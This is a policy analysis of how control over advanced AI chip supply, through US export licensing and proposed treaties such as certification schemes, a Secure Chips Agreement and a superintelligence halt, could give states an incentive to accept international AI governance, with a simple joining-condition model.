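# Access to Advanced AI Chips as an Incentive for States to Join International AI Governance Arrangements

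## Why do states want AI chips, and who can withhold them?

A small group of governments can grant or refuse advanced AI chips to all other states, and several proposals for international AI governance rely on this power. In the simplest version, a state accepts certain rules on AI, and in return its companies, universities and public bodies may buy chips they could not otherwise get, for as long as the state keeps its commitments. This arrangement is called conditional access. The United States already attaches conditions to chip sales, but these mostly concern where the chips end up and which countries the buyer sides with, and only rarely what AI the buyer builds.

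### What the chips are for

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H200 or the chips in its newer Blackwell line. These chips descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data, and this takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and one chip performs 10¹⁵ per second, which are realistic round numbers, a single chip would need about 3,000 years to finish the run. Thirty thousand chips would need about five and a half weeks, or somewhat longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed.

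Generating a single answer with a trained model takes little computing power, but a service with millions of users has to run many copies of the model at once. A state that never trains a large model of its own therefore still needs to own or rent chips.

Computing power, or compute, is easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that somebody has to supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this property excludability. They add that large clusters are hard to hide, that officials can count chips and measure their speed, and that very few companies make the chips.

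A supplier that withholds chips can keep a state from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and from using AI widely, but it cannot keep the state for long from capabilities that others had a few years earlier. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. On that trend, a model that took 8,000 chips to train would take about 1,000 two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1. R1 performed roughly as well as o1 and used much less compute than comparable Western models. Egan still thinks compute is decisive for leadership, and cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that his company's problem was the ban on chips and never money.

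According to Egan, states want AI chips because governments increasingly believe that the leading country in AI will gain scientific, military, intelligence and economic advantages, and many also hope that AI will improve health care and education. Some states are seeking large numbers of chips. The agreement that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reached with the United States in May 2025, for example, includes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

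Many of these states could rent computing capacity instead of buying chips. American companies dominate the world market for cloud computing, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), and would gladly sell them capacity. But a ministry that runs its services on rented machines depends on a foreign company and on the law of that company's home state. Egan reports that even close allies of the United States have begun to call for non-American compute. A state that owns its chips no longer needs the foreign cloud, but it still needs the foreign chipmaker to expand or replace its hardware.

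### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a California company, designs the H200 AI chip but has no factory to make it. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for this memory, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC or a specialist packaging company joins the memory and processor into one unit. A server maker then builds the unit into a server for a data centre, whose owner may use it or rent it out.

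The supplier states are those whose companies control steps in chip production that others cannot replace. They are chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies supply chipmaking machines and materials. The American government can forbid Nvidia to sell finished chips to a particular buyer. Taiwan could block their export, and South Korea could withhold the memory they need. The Dutch government can stop the sale of a lithography machine, which does not cut off any particular chip but prevents the refused state from building a factory that would end its dependence on TSMC. Controls on machines therefore preserve the leverage that suppliers use when they restrict chips, for as long as Chinese industry has no equivalent machines.

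A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 also requires chip factories and packaging companies to get a US licence before delivering certain advanced chips, wherever the customer is, if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" under the rule. Designers from Israel, among others, cannot qualify as authorized, and those without approved status face immediate disruption, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. A company that designs its own chips can therefore lose access to them even if it has never tried to buy from Nvidia, because the factory cannot deliver them without a licence.

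### How a government stops a sale

The American controls took their present form on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued a rule aimed at China. According to the official summary in BIS (2022), the rule controls advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also requires a licence for specific activities by which "U.S. persons" support the making of certain chips in China. For 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist called the Entity List, it widened the range of foreign-made goods that they could obtain only under licence. To avoid disrupting the wider supply, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let companies continue limited manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere.

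Even the strictest of these measures is legally a licence requirement. As CSIS explains, the government prohibits a sale by requiring a licence for it and announcing that it will review applications with a "presumption of denial".

The seller, whether Nvidia or another company shipping the chip, first compares it with the control list, which sets thresholds for an AI chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to chip area. The seller then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If these call for a licence and no exception applies, it files an application. BIS considers the item and its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the case. The announced review policy influences the outcome. It can be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval or case-by-case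 review.

The licence goes to a company, so a promise of chips to a state in an international bargain can be kept only if the licence application passes review under the policy for that state. A licence can also carry conditions, which makes it well suited to granting conditional access, though the process is loosely run. Officials of the reviewing departments told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions.

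All this would be of little use if it covered only goods that leave from American ports, since the H200 comes out of a factory in Taiwan. The legal device that closes the gap is the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under American law in either of two cases:

- it is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software;
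- it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or that contains a "major component" which is one, meaning equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.

The second case matters most, because practically every factory for high-end chips uses some American machines. SK Hynix and Samsung use them to make all their chips, and the US government relies on this to restrict the two companies' sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

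Whether a sale that falls under American law also needs a licence depends on a separate check of destination, user and use. Each version of the rule also has a geographical scope, and the scope for AI chips has grown. In the text of November 2024, it covered goods bound for listed groups of countries, and goods for companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed states, wherever those companies operated. It now covers all destinations, and the rule of November 2026 left that unchanged, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's briefing. US officials therefore have authority over an AI chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Brazil, even if the chip never enters the United States.

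In 2023, the United States also extended the licence requirements beyond China to several other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because officials feared that Chinese organisations were renting AI chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies. By late 2026, the requirements covered shipments to about 45 countries, according to *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a briefing from the legal directory Legal 500. Controls aimed at China had thus given the United States something to negotiate about with dozens of states that were not its rivals.

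### What a supplier can ask for

Suppliers want three kinds of things in those negotiations. The three are easy to confuse because a single deal may include all of them.

Safety terms cover what AI a state allows anyone to train or run on its territory, and who may check. Sastry and colleagues discuss several measures that could serve as such terms, including compulsory reports on large training runs, an international register of chips, limits on how many chips a user may connect, and requirements that several parties consent before a risky training run begins. Such terms benefit everyone a dangerous system might harm, including states that sign nothing. However, they can miss some specialised systems, such as military ones, that can be dangerous with very little compute.

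Security terms commit the buyer to keeping the chips where the seller sent them and preventing forbidden users from getting access through theft, resale or rental. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration later declined to enforce. Under the rule, a company from the large middle group of countries could get far more chips by making verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security. The company also had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. That promise restricts how AI is used, so it is closer to a safety term, although it was part of a security programme.

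Alignment terms concern the buyer's politics and business ties. The clearest case is G42, a technology company in the UAE. After months of negotiation, it sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. In exchange, it got access to Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Biden administration valued the deal for drawing a "swing state" away from China's technology companies and for the security practices that came with it. Egan recommends more deals like this, and lists aligning such states with the United States among the aims of chip policy.

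The distinction matters most when someone cites a deal as proof that chips can secure good behaviour. The G42 deal shows that the offer of chips can make a company change its suppliers and guard its data centres better. It does not show that a government would let foreign inspectors examine its most advanced AI projects, a deeper intrusion that the buyer would probably want the supplier to accept too. The kinds overlap in places. A well-guarded data centre protects chips from smugglers and also protects the weights of a dangerous model from thieves, which would be useful for a safety agreement anyway.

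### Reward or punishment

Whether a state sees these terms as a condition of exchange or as a threat depends on the access it had before. A state whose companies could buy chips without a licence is worse off once they need one, even if officials grant licences freely. The same requirement benefits a state that has faced refusals or long delays, provided it comes with a presumption of approval.

The November 2026 rule imposed a licence requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS saw a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there would be diverted. This hurt companies from those countries, but buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor waits for one, which pushes Malaysia back towards the rented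 compute that many states hope to escape.

The UAE also needs licences for most shipments under the rule, but with a presumption of approval, and certain approved companies need none. Holland & Knight list this among the new restrictions, while the Legal 500 briefing presents it as preserving favourable treatment that the UAE won in July 2026. Both descriptions are accurate and differ only in their starting point. The present terms are a reward compared with the years after 2023, when the UAE negotiated for months over its licences.

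The AI Diffusion Rule would have given eighteen allies practically unrestricted access and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A capped country could double its limit by reaching an agreement with the United States. Relative to the cap, an agreement would have added about 50,000 chips. But the capped group included India and almost two dozen NATO members, and any of them that had previously bought without limit would still have faced a new ceiling after signing. The Carnegie Endowment warned that other nations might see this as coercion, but noted that the caps would matter only to the few countries able to build very large data centres.

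A supplier can therefore create the reward it offers by first restricting access that buyers used to have. It can also influence states it has not restricted. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule of November 2026 allows the US Secretary of Commerce to add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. States that still buy freely thus have some reason to stay on good terms with Washington before anyone has made them an offer.

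## What would the proposed chip agreements offer and demand?

The US government alone sets the conditions it attaches to chips, and it can change them by issuing a new rule. Several researchers have proposed putting the exchange into an international agreement, so that a state would know what it must do to buy chips and what it would lose by refusing. In four fairly detailed proposals from 2023 to 2025, member states regulate AI within their borders and can refuse chips to states that do not. The proposals differ on who judges whether a state has kept its commitments and on what a state that has kept them may do with its chips. Some would let compliant states develop frontier AI under supervision, while one would forbid almost everyone to develop it.

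### Certifying states rather than companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify states, rather than individual companies or models. It would check whether a state has written the standards into law and can enforce them.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. National regulators act on the agency's standards. For example, if the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of them, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

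Trager and colleagues sketch a standard for AI under which each state would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A developer would tell its regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware, and the developer or a third party would assess the risks. Data centres would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed companies and report customers who train frontier models. A state without the staff for this could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

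Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of AI-reliant products from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to export chips to those states. The two measures would hurt different countries. The import ban would cost a state customers if its companies sell AI products abroad, even if it had all the chips it needed. It would hardly affect a state that wants chips mainly for its own hospitals and ministries. Trager and colleagues concede that the import ban is also harder to apply, because software is harder to control than physical goods, but they expect control methods to evolve. They consider both measures compatible with international trade law on its face, since the law allows non-arbitrary safety measures and makes exceptions for essential security interests.

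However, Trager and colleagues describe certification as probably necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because other considerations already shape the export restrictions. This weakens the offer, since a state could meet every safety term and still be refused a licence because of its ties to China.

In the basic version, each member decides whether to adopt the trade restrictions. A member that cuts off a violator loses business, while the others gain the added safety without losing any, so each has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. The stronger version addresses this by making the restrictions a condition of certification. After a transition period, a state could be certified only if its law barred the relevant trade with uncertified states. A member that kept selling chips to a violator would risk losing its certification, and with it its access to chips and markets.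 Members would then enforce the restrictions by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

Trager and colleagues see two drawbacks. States would need more political will to launch such an agreement, and the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that reduces it to the basic version or ends it. For example, if a very large market left, the remaining members' laws would require them to stop trading with it in AI goods. Some might find this too expensive and repeal those laws. They would then lose their own certification, and the rest would have to stop this trade with them too. But Trager and colleagues point out that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation.

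The design covers only civilian AI, so it would not govern what a certified state's army or intelligence services train. It also leaves home governments to inspect leading developers, because an inspector who knows enough to judge a frontier model may also learn how to build one. International certification of the states with the most dangerous systems would therefore depend heavily on those states' own regulators.

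### Starting with the allies

Trager and colleagues also consider a club of aligned states that sets standards for its members without waiting for the rest of the world. Members would share sensitive information more readily and could agree faster, but outsiders would have less reason to accept the rules as legitimate or to follow them. A club can also coexist with a global regime, with stricter rules inside the club.

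Chips suit a club unusually well because few states supply them and most of those states are allies. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement with the United States and its democratic allies at its core, and estimates that they hold more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they committed to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping non-members from undermining these efforts, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

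O'Keefe presents the commitments as a package, and it is worth seeing what happens if any of them is missing:

- **Without non-proliferation**, a non-member could attract capital and talent with looser rules, or build the dangerous systems that members had agreed not to build.
- **Without benefit-sharing**, states with little AI industry would bear the costs of regulation and get little back. O'Keefe sees shared benefits as compensation for these costs and as a source of legitimacy.
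- **Without safety regulation**, members would be spreading systems that nobody had shown to be safe, and would have no good ground for refusing chips to others. O'Keefe spells this link out less than the other two, but it follows from his promise to share *safe* frontier systems.

The safety rules would be narrow, leaving a model to national law if tests showed that it lacked capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. A central organisation would publish standards, and members would implement them. Its experts would inspect or evaluate members, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe does not say who would decide on an expulsion or how the state could return.

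Expulsion also deprives a state only of benefits it has not yet received. O'Keefe warns that under a badly designed scheme a state could defect "but still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. Some of the benefits he lists are much easier to withdraw than others. A supplier can end subsidised access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot easily recover cash.

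He also questions whether the agreement could work at all. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material he compares them with. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at a cost states would accept. The agreement would work best if private companies developed frontier AI and governments regulated them in good faith, but governments may regulate their national champions leniently or develop the systems themselves. If China built an independent chip industry, he writes, excluding China would seriously weaken the agreement.

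### Adding a safety condition to export controls

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments might build a similar agreement from their existing export controls. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members would refuse large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state not found to comply with those safeguards.

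The Secure Chips Agreement would come in four phases:

1. Companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would do for a start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. The registry becomes a chain of custody, which records who is responsible for each chip at any moment. Auditors make random checks, and if a chip disappears, its last recorded holder has to answer for it.
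3. Members require hardware-enabled mechanisms in new chips, for example to confirm a chip's location or to stop it working unless someone renews its permission.
4. Members withhold large quantities of chips from states that do not take part in the International AI Agency.

Only the fourth phase depends on how a state governs AI. A government that just wanted to stop smuggling to China would still have good reason to carry out the other three. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because governments can strengthen their controls now and decide later whether to attach a safety condition. The arrangement is less attractive to a buyer, since a state that helps build the registry cannot be sure that the fourth phase will ever come or what the safeguards will require.

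Those safeguards would have to develop separately. Belfield expects them to grow out of tests of new models by government AI safety institutes, cooperation between the institutes, and agreements at international AI summits, followed by monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. The agency he proposes would monitor particular companies and computing clusters, and might inspect them itself, whereas the one proposed by Trager and colleagues would mainly certify the states that oversee them. Belfield considers this a difference of degree.

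He also argues that refusal would hurt because new generations of chips quickly make older ones uncompetitive. A state therefore cannot buy a large stock, break its commitments and stay at the frontier. It has to keep buying, and members can reconsider its access each time. Exclusion need not be permanent, since members could reassess a state that began to comply. Governments could use the same pressure at home by letting a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if it submits to oversight.

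Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, the development of AI that needs less compute, and rival chip industries, but answers that the existing controls already do this. Other states might think it unfair that some are allowed a powerful technology and others are denied it, and large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent the limits. China might see the agreement as hostile, though Belfield argues that it would at least offer a way to regain access, which the 2024 controls did not. The plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. If that changed, he writes, his scenarios would be "much less motivating".

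### Chips without frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a much darker view of the dangers of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believe that nobody knows how to build it safely and that a halt might have to last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and both accept its limits.

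The draft sorts training runs by size. Anyone could carry out a run of less than 10²² operations without permission. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft bans anything larger, and sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft's highest limit. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

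The draft also restricts unmonitored hardware to make these limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold by calculating how long runs of different sizes would take on such a cluster. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore carry out a medium-sized run without being monitored, but a banned run would be impractical.

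A party could buy AI chips from another party with a presumption of approval, although the technical body would have to authorise and track each transfer. Sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China, even for a sale between parties. Scher and colleagues explain that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave with the means to supply itself for much longer. Non-parties would also need authorisation to buy many advanced non-AI chips.

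After delivery, a member's chips in declared facilities would remain under continuous verification by methods such as on-site inspections, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Private owners could keep their chips, but would have to switch them off if the technical body could not confirm that their use was permitted. The main permitted use would be running existing AI systems.

Scher and colleagues describe the right to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. A state that buys chips freely today would keep only part of that freedom and would also have to accept inspectors. The draft also leaves a gap, because a non-party could still rent monitored chips in a member state unless members decided to forbid this too. If it only wanted to run existing models, joining would let it own the chips but give it few new uses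 for them. The coalition could also put pressure on a state through diplomacy and sanctions, and might take further steps to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues think their agreement is better than the alternative, but they acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, might expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

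Scher and colleagues also doubt that limits on compute would be enough on their own. They cite an estimate, close to Egan's, that better algorithms cut compute needs threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ operations when the agreement began would take only 10²² a little over four years later, which is small enough to escape all monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and better AI chips. Verification is another weak point. They think reliable ways to monitor chips remotely may need two to five more years of development, and they do not know how hard it would be to check how people use existing models.

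### The terms compared

| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies chips** | Participating states | The United States and its allies | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Parties, with each transfer authorised by the technical body |
| **What members must do** | License frontier models, developers and large data centres; in the stronger version, also restrict trade with uncertified states | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits and prevent proliferation | Follow the agency's safeguards and track advanced chips | Stay below the training limits, declare clusters, accept inspection and restrict research |
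| **What non-parties lose** | Markets for AI products and, if members choose, chips and other AI inputs | Chips, and possibly large-scale cloud access and high-risk models | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | AI chips, chipmaking machines and free purchase of other advanced chips |
| **Who makes the compliance finding** | The International AI Organization | Experts and fellow members assess compliance; who decides on expulsion is open | The International AI Agency monitors; members decide on access | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
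| **How a state gains or regains access** | It meets the standards and obtains certification, though exporters may still refuse | It accepts the three commitments; no procedure for return after expulsion | It complies, and members reassess | It joins, which changes presumed denial into presumed approval |

### Where the designs conflict

Suppose that a state has a capable regulator and secure data centres, and one of its companies wants to train a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ operations. Belfield's design, which begins extra scrutiny at this figure, would require the company to submit a risk assessment. If the regulator approved, the company could train the model on chips that the state's good conduct had helped it obtain. Trager and colleagues would also allow the run under licence. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit it however good the state's regulation, because the run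 would use a hundred times the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. One of the other two designs uses that same figure as the threshold above which a developer needs a licence.

The limits would probably also move in opposite directions over time. Belfield expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise, so that regulators deal only with a few of the largest systems. Scher and colleagues worry that smaller training runs could become dangerous as algorithms improve, so their limits would fall unless the research restrictions worked.

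This changes which states the offer of chips could persuade. A state that hopes to lead in AI might accept inspections in return for the hardware to develop frontier models. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, it would get only the assurance that its rivals had stopped developing them too, which matters to a government only if it fears superintelligence or expects to lose the race. A state that wants chips for public services could get much the same from any of the four designs, though it would be supervised more closely under this one.

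The restrictions on research would also weaken one way suppliers could press non-parties to join. Belfield relies on chips becoming outdated quickly. If an agreement slowed the design of better chips, a non-party's old chips would stay competitive for longer, so the state would have less need to join until they wore out.

None of the four designs clearly obliges a supplier to sell once an independent body has found that the buyer complies, so a state could take on costly and intrusive duties and still depend on suppliers' goodwill for its chips. Trager and colleagues would have an international organisation assess states, but exporters could still refuse to sell to a state it had certified. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including its authorisation of a sale.

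The designs are more alike in their first steps. Belfield begins with a chip registry, Trager and colleagues recommend exploring one, and Scher and colleagues would require each party to submit a register of its larger clusters within 120 days. Governments could build such a registry before deciding between licensed development and a halt. But a state that had disclosed its chips for a licensing system would find it harder to hide them if the members later chose a halt, and a cautious government would probably consider this before disclosing anything.

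### From proposal to policy

All four designs came from outside government and are presented as work still to be done. In 2023 Trager and colleagues urged states to use a global summit to start a process that would settle the structure of the proposed regime within six months. A year later, Belfield cited two summits, an interim scientific report and a planned network of government safety institutes, but still described an international agency with powers to monitor AI as something for the future. He added that policymakers did not need to commit to the agency or the Secure Chips Agreement any time soon. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

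The US licensing system already has some of the mechanisms these designs would need, but the US government has used them mainly for security and alignment terms. The four designs would add a test of how the buyer's state governs AI.

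## When is joining worth it to a state?

If a government signs one of these agreements, a supplier may still refuse to sell it chips, and if it stays out, it may get them anyway. A small model shows how these chances combine with the value of the chips and the burden of the commitments. The model is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

### The joining condition

The model has five terms:

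- **G** is the value of the compute that a member would have, minus the value of the state's outside option. The outside option is the compute it could obtain without joining, from its own stock, another supplier, rented capacity or illegal trade.
- **p** is the chance that a member really gets the chips.
- **q** is the chance that suppliers really deny them to a non-party.
- **k** is the cost of the commitments, including inspections, abandoned projects and political trouble at home.
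- **r** is any gain in security that depends on this particular state joining.

The condition for joining follows in four steps:

1. Call the value of the outside option O. The compute of a member that gets its chips is then worth O + G.
2. A state that joins has O + G with probability p, and otherwise falls back on O. On average that is O + pG. It also gains r and pays k, so joining is worth O + pG + r − k.
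3. A state that stays out has only O if suppliers deny it chips, which happens with probability q. With probability 1 − q it gets them anyway and has O + G. On average, staying out is worth O + (1 − q)G.
4. Joining pays when the result of step 2 is larger than that of step 3. O cancels out, which leaves **(p + q − 1)G + r > k**.

The factor p + q − 1 equals p − (1 − q), the chance of getting chips as a member minus the chance of getting them as an outsider. If a supplier sells to everyone, p is 1 and q is 0, so the factor is zero. It is also zero if the supplier refuses everyone. In both cases the state gains no access by signing, however valuable the chips are to it.

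In these three examples r is zero:

| Situation | G | p | q | (p + q − 1)G | k | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable suppliers and a poor outside option | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 3 | Join |
| A rival supplier appears | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 | Refuse |
| Suppliers keep neither promises nor threats reliably | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |

In the second example the state wants chips as much as before, but it can now get most of what it needs elsewhere. The next section covers how good this outside option is in reality and how fast it is improving.

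In the third example, the chips are as valuable as in the first, but the state doubts both that it will get them if it signs (p) and that it will go without them if it refuses (q). A supplier can offset a less credible promise with a more credible threat, or the reverse. If q stays at 0.8, p can fall to 0.5 before the state becomes indifferent between signing and refusing. None of the four designs clearly obliges a supplier to sell to a state that complies, so p could be well below 1 under all of them.

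Step 2 somewhat overstates the value of the supplier's offer, because it assumes that a member that gets no chips keeps its full outside option. Joining can damage that option. The Emirati company G42 removed its Huawei equipment to get American chips, and if the chips had never come, it would have been worse off than before the deal. A careful government would add this risk to k.

### How much can the supplier ask?

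In the first example, the state gains 7 from better access and gives up 3, for a net gain of 4. A supplier that knew these numbers could add demands until k was just under 7. The state would still sign, but it would keep almost none of the gain. A later section covers whether such a division is fair.

Suppliers rarely know how much a state values chips, and an international agreement usually sets the same terms for many states. Suppose three states have the same p and q as in the first example, but their values of G are 10, 6 and 4. Better access is then worth 7, 4.2 and 2.8 to them. If k is 2.5, all three join. If k is 4, the third stays out, and if k is 6, only the first joins. A supplier that wants strict rules would therefore choose different terms from one that wants many members.

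The model treats access as a single decision, but Belfield's argument about ageing chips depends on repeated deliveries. Suppose a delivery gives a state compute worth 10 in its first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, as newer chips overtake the old ones. Ignoring what the state pays for the hardware, a single delivery is worth 17.5 over three years, while a new delivery every year gives the state compute worth 10 each year, or 30 in total. If suppliers cut it off after the first year, it loses 12.5. If its commitments reduce its benefit by 3 a year, it would gain only 6 by dropping them for the other two years, so it has reason to keep them. If chips held their full value for three years, the state would lose nothing by being cut off and would still gain the 6.

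### Where the leverage comes from

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, offer a general explanation of how a few states come to control q. They argue that many global economic networks grow unevenly, so that some points, or hubs, have far more connections than others. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut its adversaries off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information about everyone who uses the hub (the "panopticon effect"). They tested the argument's plausibility on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

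The chip supply chain has hubs of this kind, and American rules on foreign-made products give the US government authority over goods that pass through these hubs. Using the chokepoint raises q and keeps the outside option poor. The panopticon effect would help suppliers identify rule-breakers, because orders, shipments and cloud accounts leave records with a few companies. The analogy with SWIFT is imperfect because a bank needs the messaging system for every payment, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery whether or not its seller approves.

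Farrell and Newman also discuss the possible overuse of these tools and how targeted states respond. A state that expects to lose access has reason to look for another supplier or build up its own industry. If it succeeds, its G is lower the next time suppliers make it an offer. Each refusal may therefore raise q today but lower G later. The model above does not include this effect because it covers only one decision.

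### Does it matter whether the offer feels like a threat?

In the model, failing to gain chips is equivalent to losing them. Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, warned political scientists against this simplification. A promise of $100 for complying and a threat to take away $100 for refusing make refusal equally expensive, but people react to them differently. Baldwin distinguishes the two by what the target expects when the attempt to influence it begins. Anything better than it expected is a reward, and anything worse is a punishment.

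Baldwin also describes how a government can use punishment to make a later reward look attractive. He observes, using an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, that an offer to stop tipping a boat is attractive only to someone whose boat is already tipping. Restricting chip sales and then offering exemptions works the same way.

According to Baldwin, threats tend to cause fear and resistance and make the target less willing to cooperate on other matters and in later years. Promises tend to have the opposite effects. A government that sees the chip offer as a threat would face a higher k, because it would also have to justify giving in. Baldwin put these forward as hypotheses, partly borrowed from research outside politics, and did not measure the size of these effects between states.

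He also points out that promises tend to cost more when they succeed and threats when they fail. Chips fit this pattern unusually because the buyer pays for its reward. A successful offer brings the chipmaker revenue, and the burden falls mainly on other customers, who get fewer chips if factories cannot fill every order. In that case, p could fall as more states join. When a threat fails and the supplier state carries it out, the chipmaker loses a sale, so it has good reason to lobby for exceptions, which lower q.

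Another difficulty with rewards is that a government known for buying off opponents gives others a reason to become opponents. Baldwin mentions the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had an incentive to keep a communist threat alive to receive American aid. Similarly, a state might court a rival chip supplier, or announce a frontier AI project it did not want, to get better terms.

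### Friends and rivals

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why governments often threaten the states least likely to yield. In the model, both sides consider what a break in trade would cost them now and how often they expect to clash later. A government that expects many disputes with a rival is more willing to threaten it, but the rival expects those disputes too and fears that conceding now would weaken it in the next one. Governments threaten allies less often but tend to get more when they do, because an ally has less to fear from conceding.

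Two cases from the early 1990s fit the argument. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building, and in 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees. The demands were very different, and two cases cannot establish a general rule.

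In the joining condition, expected conflict raises k for a rival, because inspections and disclosures could help its opponent later. Expected conflict probably also affects p and q. Suppose an ally is almost certain to get chips if it joins (p = 0.95) but doubts that Washington would cut it off if it stayed out (q = 0.2). If G is 10, joining improves its expected access by only 1.5. A rival might believe the threat (q = 0.9) but expect Washington to find a reason to refuse it chips even after it complies (p = 0.3). Joining would then improve the rival's expected access by 2. If k is 3 for both states, neither would join for the chips alone.

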